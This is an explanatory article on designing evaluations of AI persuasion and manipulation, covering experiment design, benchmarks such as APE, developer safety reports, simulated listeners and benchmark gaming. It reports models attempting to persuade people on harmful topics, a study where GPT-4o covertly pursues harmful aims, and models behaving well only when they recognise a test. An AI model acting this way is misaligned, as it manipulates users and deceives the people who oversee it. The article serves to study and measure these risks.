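A chatbot can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. An evaluator who runs several tests on the same conversations can see how the results are related, such as whether the most persuasive model also leaves out the most evidence. Running them together also costs less, because every test can use the same participants and transcripts.

1. Choose a few dozen factual questions, each with a true and a false answer, and a few dozen contested ones, each with two opposing positions.
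2. Ask each participant to rate one of these claims from 0 to 100.
3. Randomly assign participants to talk about it with the model or to join a comparison group that chats about something unrelated.
4. Randomly instruct the model to persuade the participant or to inform them, or give it no special instruction.
5. If the instruction is to persuade, toss a coin to decide which side the model takes.
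6. Ask participants for the same rating straight after the conversation and again a month later.
7. Grade the transcripts for faulty reasoning, omitted evidence, manipulative cues and, on contested questions, how fairly the model represented each view.

The coin toss ensures that the model defends false answers as well as true ones. The three instructions answer different questions:

| Instruction | What it tests | Main outcome |
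|---|---|---|
| Persuade | What the model can do for someone who wants to use it to persuade | Movement towards the assigned side |
| Inform | Whether the model can present the evidence fairly when asked | Movement towards the truth, and what the model left out |
| None | What ordinary users get | The same, plus any drift towards one side of contested questions |

A drift doesn't always mean the model is at fault. If people who ask about free buses end up 4 points more in favour, the model may have been one-sided, or the facts may favour free buses by most people's standards. Adding a group that reads a balanced briefing would show how far the facts alone move people.

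Akbulut and colleagues' Google DeepMind study of manipulation already uses much of this design, but its questions had no agreed correct answers, so it couldn't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

Researchers shouldn't leave people believing a harmful falsehood for the month before the delayed rating. In the conspiracy experiments, participants got a correction straight away, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without one. An evaluator could use trivial falsehoods for the delayed rating, such as a false claim about who invented the stapler, although people may forget these faster than beliefs they care about.

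### Two models with the same persuasion effect

Suppose an evaluator tests two invented models on the factual questions and gets these persuasion effects:

| | Arguing for true answers | Arguing for false answers | Average | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A study that reported only the average would find the two models equally persuasive. But if each argued for the true answer half the time, Model A would move people an average of 4 points towards the truth per conversation, while Model B would produce no net movement.

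**Model A: (14 − 6) ÷ 2 = 4 points**

**Model B: (10 − 10) ÷ 2 = 0 points**

On this measure, Model A would do more good than harm if it argued for the truth more than 30% of the time, while Model B would have to do so more than half the time.

The transcripts might show why Model A does worse with false answers. Perhaps it stops arguing in 40% of those conversations and moves nobody, but moves people 10 points in the other 60%, for an average of 6. It would then be as persuasive as Model B when it does argue for a falsehood. Anyone who could train it to keep arguing might raise that average to 10, which would shrink its truth advantage from 8 points to 4. This is only a rough estimate, because the model may stop arguing on the falsehoods that are hardest to defend.

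### Why a profile is better than a total

The evaluator could combine all the measures into one score, which would make models easy to rank. Suppose the transcripts of the same two models get these grades out of 100:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy | 95 | 70 |
| Relevant evidence included | 50 | 85 |
| Replies without manipulative cues | 95 | 70 |
| Coverage of people's views | 60 | 75 |
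| **Average** | **75** | **75** |

Model A misleads people with true statements, while Model B makes things up and pressures people. Their developers need to fix different problems, but you can't tell that from the average. The ranking also depends on how much each measure counts. Counting accuracy twice puts Model A ahead by 79 to 74, and counting the evidence included twice puts Model B ahead by 77 to 70.

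A developer who has a separate score for each measure still has to decide whether to release the model. Setting a minimum for each score beforehand would help. A company choosing a model for a medical helpline, for example, might reject any that scores below 90 on claim accuracy, however well it does on everything else. If the company used a total score instead, a model that invented drug trials could still pass because its coverage was good.

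Reporting more measures also makes false positives more likely. An evaluator who compares two identical models on 20 independent measures, using the usual 5% significance threshold, will find on average one significant difference by chance. The evaluator should therefore name the most important comparisons in advance.

### How many participants it takes

The truth advantage is a difference between two effects, so estimating it as precisely as a single effect takes about four times as many people. Suppose participants' ratings, after adjusting for their first ratings, have a standard deviation of 20 points (a measure of their typical spread around the average).

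| Estimate | Participants | Groups | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasion effect | 1,600 | 2 groups of 800 | ±2 points |
| Truth advantage | 1,600 | 4 groups of 400 | ±4 points |
| Truth advantage | 6,400 | 4 groups of 1,600 | ±2 points |

The truth advantage needs four groups because true and false claims each need people who talk with the model and people who don't. Two things make it less precise:

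- Each effect now rests on half as many people, which doubles its variance (the square of its standard error).
- Subtracting one effect from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again.

The variance is therefore four times as large. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of participants, so offsetting the increase takes four times as many.

With 1,600 participants, the interval for Model A's advantage of 8 points would run from 4 to 12, which is clearly above zero. The evaluation could easily miss an advantage of 3 points. If the advantage is half as large as the persuasion effect, detecting it equally reliably takes 16 times as many people, because the margin also has to be half as wide.

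An experiment that compares two models' truth advantages doesn't need comparison groups. Both models would share them, so those groups' results would cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one advantage from the other. All 1,600 people could therefore talk with one model or the other, again in four groups of 400, and the margin would still be ±4 points.

More participants don't make up for having too few claims. If a thousand people discussed one true and one false claim, the study would compare those two claims precisely but provide little evidence about true and false claims in general.

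### What existing benchmarks measure

Most existing benchmarks cover one part of this design. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, sort them into four types:

- People talk with a model that adapts to them, and researchers measure how their beliefs or behaviour change. This is the most realistic type, but it is expensive and often unethical for dangerous topics.
- Some people supply the prompts and others judge how persuasive the resulting messages are, as in OpenAI's ChangeMyView test and a 2024 study by Anthropic. The messages can't be tailored to the people who judge them.
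- A language model judges how persuasive a message would be to people, although such judgements have matched people's only to a limited extent.
- Language models play both persuader and listener. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, to say a particular word.

These tests mostly measure whether persuasion succeeds, while Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE) measures whether a model tries to persuade. Its 600 topics fall into six categories, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as violent crime. One model plays a listener who starts with a belief of 20 or less out of 100, and another judges whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade. Because the listener isn't real, the researchers can test topics such as terrorist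 recruitment.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found wide variation among newer models. On the plainly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers switched it from low to high reasoning, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. A single rate can therefore be misleading if it is reported without the model's settings.

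APE counts both honest and dishonest arguments as persuasion attempts. This is sensible for violent crime, where any attempt is bad, but a high attempt rate on harmless topics shows only that the model follows instructions.

### What developers report

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers both propensity and efficacy. Of 610 people in the UK, 421 talked with a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but the difference in influence between the two models was not statistically significant.

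Kowal and colleagues object that the study had too few participants to detect such a difference. They note that the odds of changing someone's mind to the model's side, relative to the cards, were more than twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro, but that the error bars covered almost the whole chart. They think the newer model is most likely more persuasive. That is a fair best guess from the averages, but the wide intervals are also compatible with no difference. Google reports only that it saw no evidence of greater efficacy, which is accurate but easy to misread as evidence that efficacy stayed the same.

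Google, however, mainly wanted to know whether the model was near a "critical capability level", at which it could change beliefs and behaviour enough to make severe harm more likely. The company sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near it. A rough estimate may be enough for that purpose. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still covers the risk of harmful manipulation.

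Developers differ in how much they test and publish. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google gave only a quick summary of its safety framework tests for that model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop testing models for persuasion risks before release and to monitor for manipulation afterwards. Monitoring can show what happens to real users, but only after the model has had a chance to influence them.

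### What European rules ask about

According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU AI Act and the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Neither a persuasion effect nor a count of manipulative cues directly measures harm. For example, someone could lose their savings after a 2-point change in opinion but be better off after a 15-point change.

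Experiments can't directly measure significant harm, because researchers can't ethically cause it to find out whether a model is able to. Akbulut and colleagues instead used small stakes, such as part of a bonus payment, as a sign of possible larger harm. They also say that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm across a society. A combined evaluation can at least show which conditions for harm are present, for example that a model moves people towards false answers about medicine and that people act on those answers, but researchers still have to judge how much harm would follow outside the study.

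### Simulated listeners

Replacing participants with language models would make a study of 6,400 conversations cheap, but the substitution works for the belief ratings only if models can predict how people's beliefs change.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested this with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or beneficial. Four models then predicted each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The actual average shift between the two ratings was 3.3 points.

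| Model | Correlation with actual shifts | Predicted average shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 |

The paper's summary reports correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 and says that models systematically underestimate how much people's opinions shift. In the detailed results, GPT-4o underestimated the shifts, but Gemini and Llama overestimated them by more than half. Giving the models people's demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference.

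A correlation of 0.46 is well above chance but not very useful for predicting individuals. GPT-4o's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average shift for everyone. Newer models may do better, but the task was also easier than simulating a listener, because the models could read what the real person had written.

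Comparing persuaders requires only averages, in which many individual errors cancel out, but a consistent bias does not. If a simulator doubled every shift, the ranking of persuaders would still be correct, but the effect sizes would be wrong. A bias that affects one kind of persuasion more than another is worse because it can also change the ranking. Llama overestimated shifts more when the hidden aim was harmful than when it was beneficial, so it could make a manipulative model look more effective than an honest one when people would respond to both equally.

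Grading the transcripts can't replace the listeners' ratings either. Shen and colleagues scored the conversations using nine measures from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion. Eight had no clear association with how far people moved, and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with it.

APE depends less on how realistic the listener is, because it measures what the persuader writes and its main results use only the first reply. But the public version, Inspect Evals' *APE*, uses GPT-4o by default as both the listener and the judge of persuasion attempts, so an evaluator should check that the results hold with a different judge.

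Simulated listeners are probably most useful for deciding what to test on people. An evaluator could run thousands of simulated conversations to find the instructions and topics that produce the worst behaviour, then test those with human participants. Running a few ordinary conditions with both people and simulated listeners would show how far to trust the other simulated results.

### Training to the test

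Once a benchmark is public, developers can improve a model's score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. FAR.AI, the organisation behind APE, sent its 2025 results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI's article *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that persuasion attempts then fell greatly in an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro and in the new GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the companies made their models generally less willing to promote harm, or mainly less willing to do so in conversations that look like APE's.

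Hidden questions can show whether a model's improvement extends beyond the published test. Suppose a model tries to persuade on 3% of the published harmful topics. If it also does so on about 3% of newly written ones, the improvement is probably real. If it does so on 40% of them, the improvement is mostly limited to the published topics. Kowal and colleagues published the code that generates APE's topics, which makes it easy to produce new ones. The evaluator should also change the format, for example by asking for a leaflet instead of a conversation.

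The same could happen to any measure in a combined evaluation. A model trained to avoid eight manipulative cues might learn to use one that isn't on the list. A model trained for a high truth advantage might stop trying to persuade people of falsehoods only when an instruction assigns it a side, as the test does. Using several measures makes this harder, because a trick that improves one score will often worsen another, but a developer could still train on all of them.

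### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, though the evidence on whether this changes its results is mixed. In one test, the model reasoned that it must not tamper with a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It behaved well, but its reason might not apply when it thinks nobody is watching.

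Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. APE's standard prompt includes a sentence announcing a research study on persuasion and another telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. When Kowal and colleagues removed both, the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful topics fell from nearly 100% to 75%. The model may have treated harmful arguments as more acceptable in a study, or the drop may have come from removing the second sentence.

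Persuasion tests are easy to distinguish from ordinary use, since few real users ask a chatbot to argue a randomly chosen side to a stranger. An evaluator could run each test once with obvious signs of an experiment and once disguised as an ordinary task, such as drafting replies for a campaign's website. If the model uses manipulative cues in 5% of its replies in the first version and 20% in the second, the first figure is too low an estimate for ordinary use. The conversations with no special instruction are the easiest to disguise, because the evaluator can use questions from real users.

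### Laboratory and real-world influence

A model that behaves the same way in and out of tests may still affect people differently outside them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, says he thinks experiments make AI look more influential than it will be. Researchers pay participants to talk with a chatbot, whereas a campaign first has to get people's attention, which Simon considers the harder part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is much smaller than one would expect from the low cost of chatbot messages.

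Experiments may instead make AI look less influential than it could be. Shen and colleagues warn that their results may understate manipulation, because they avoided high-stakes topics and studied only one conversation per person. A chatbot that remembers its users and earns their trust over months might have more influence. Kowal and colleagues add that on a topic like terrorism, even a very low success rate could cause serious harm.

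Which reading is right may depend on who is persuading. Suppose a campaign invites 10,000 people to talk with a chatbot that moves listeners 10 points, and 2% accept. The average effect across all those invited is 0.2 points. Suppose instead that 10,000 people ask a chatbot they already use about the same issue, and its slightly one-sided answer moves them 2 points. The second chatbot has a fifth of the effect per conversation but ten times the total effect, because people were already using it. Simon's argument is therefore strong for campaigns but much weaker for companies whose chatbots people already consult.

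A field experiment could measure the campaign's effect by randomly choosing whom to invite and later surveying everyone, including those who ignored the invitation and those who never got one. The results would also reflect the influence of what people heard from friends, the news and rival campaigns in the meantime. If both sides of a factual dispute used Model B and reached the same people, and the effects added up, the two 10-point shifts would cancel out. Under the same conditions, Model A would leave people 8 points closer to the truth.
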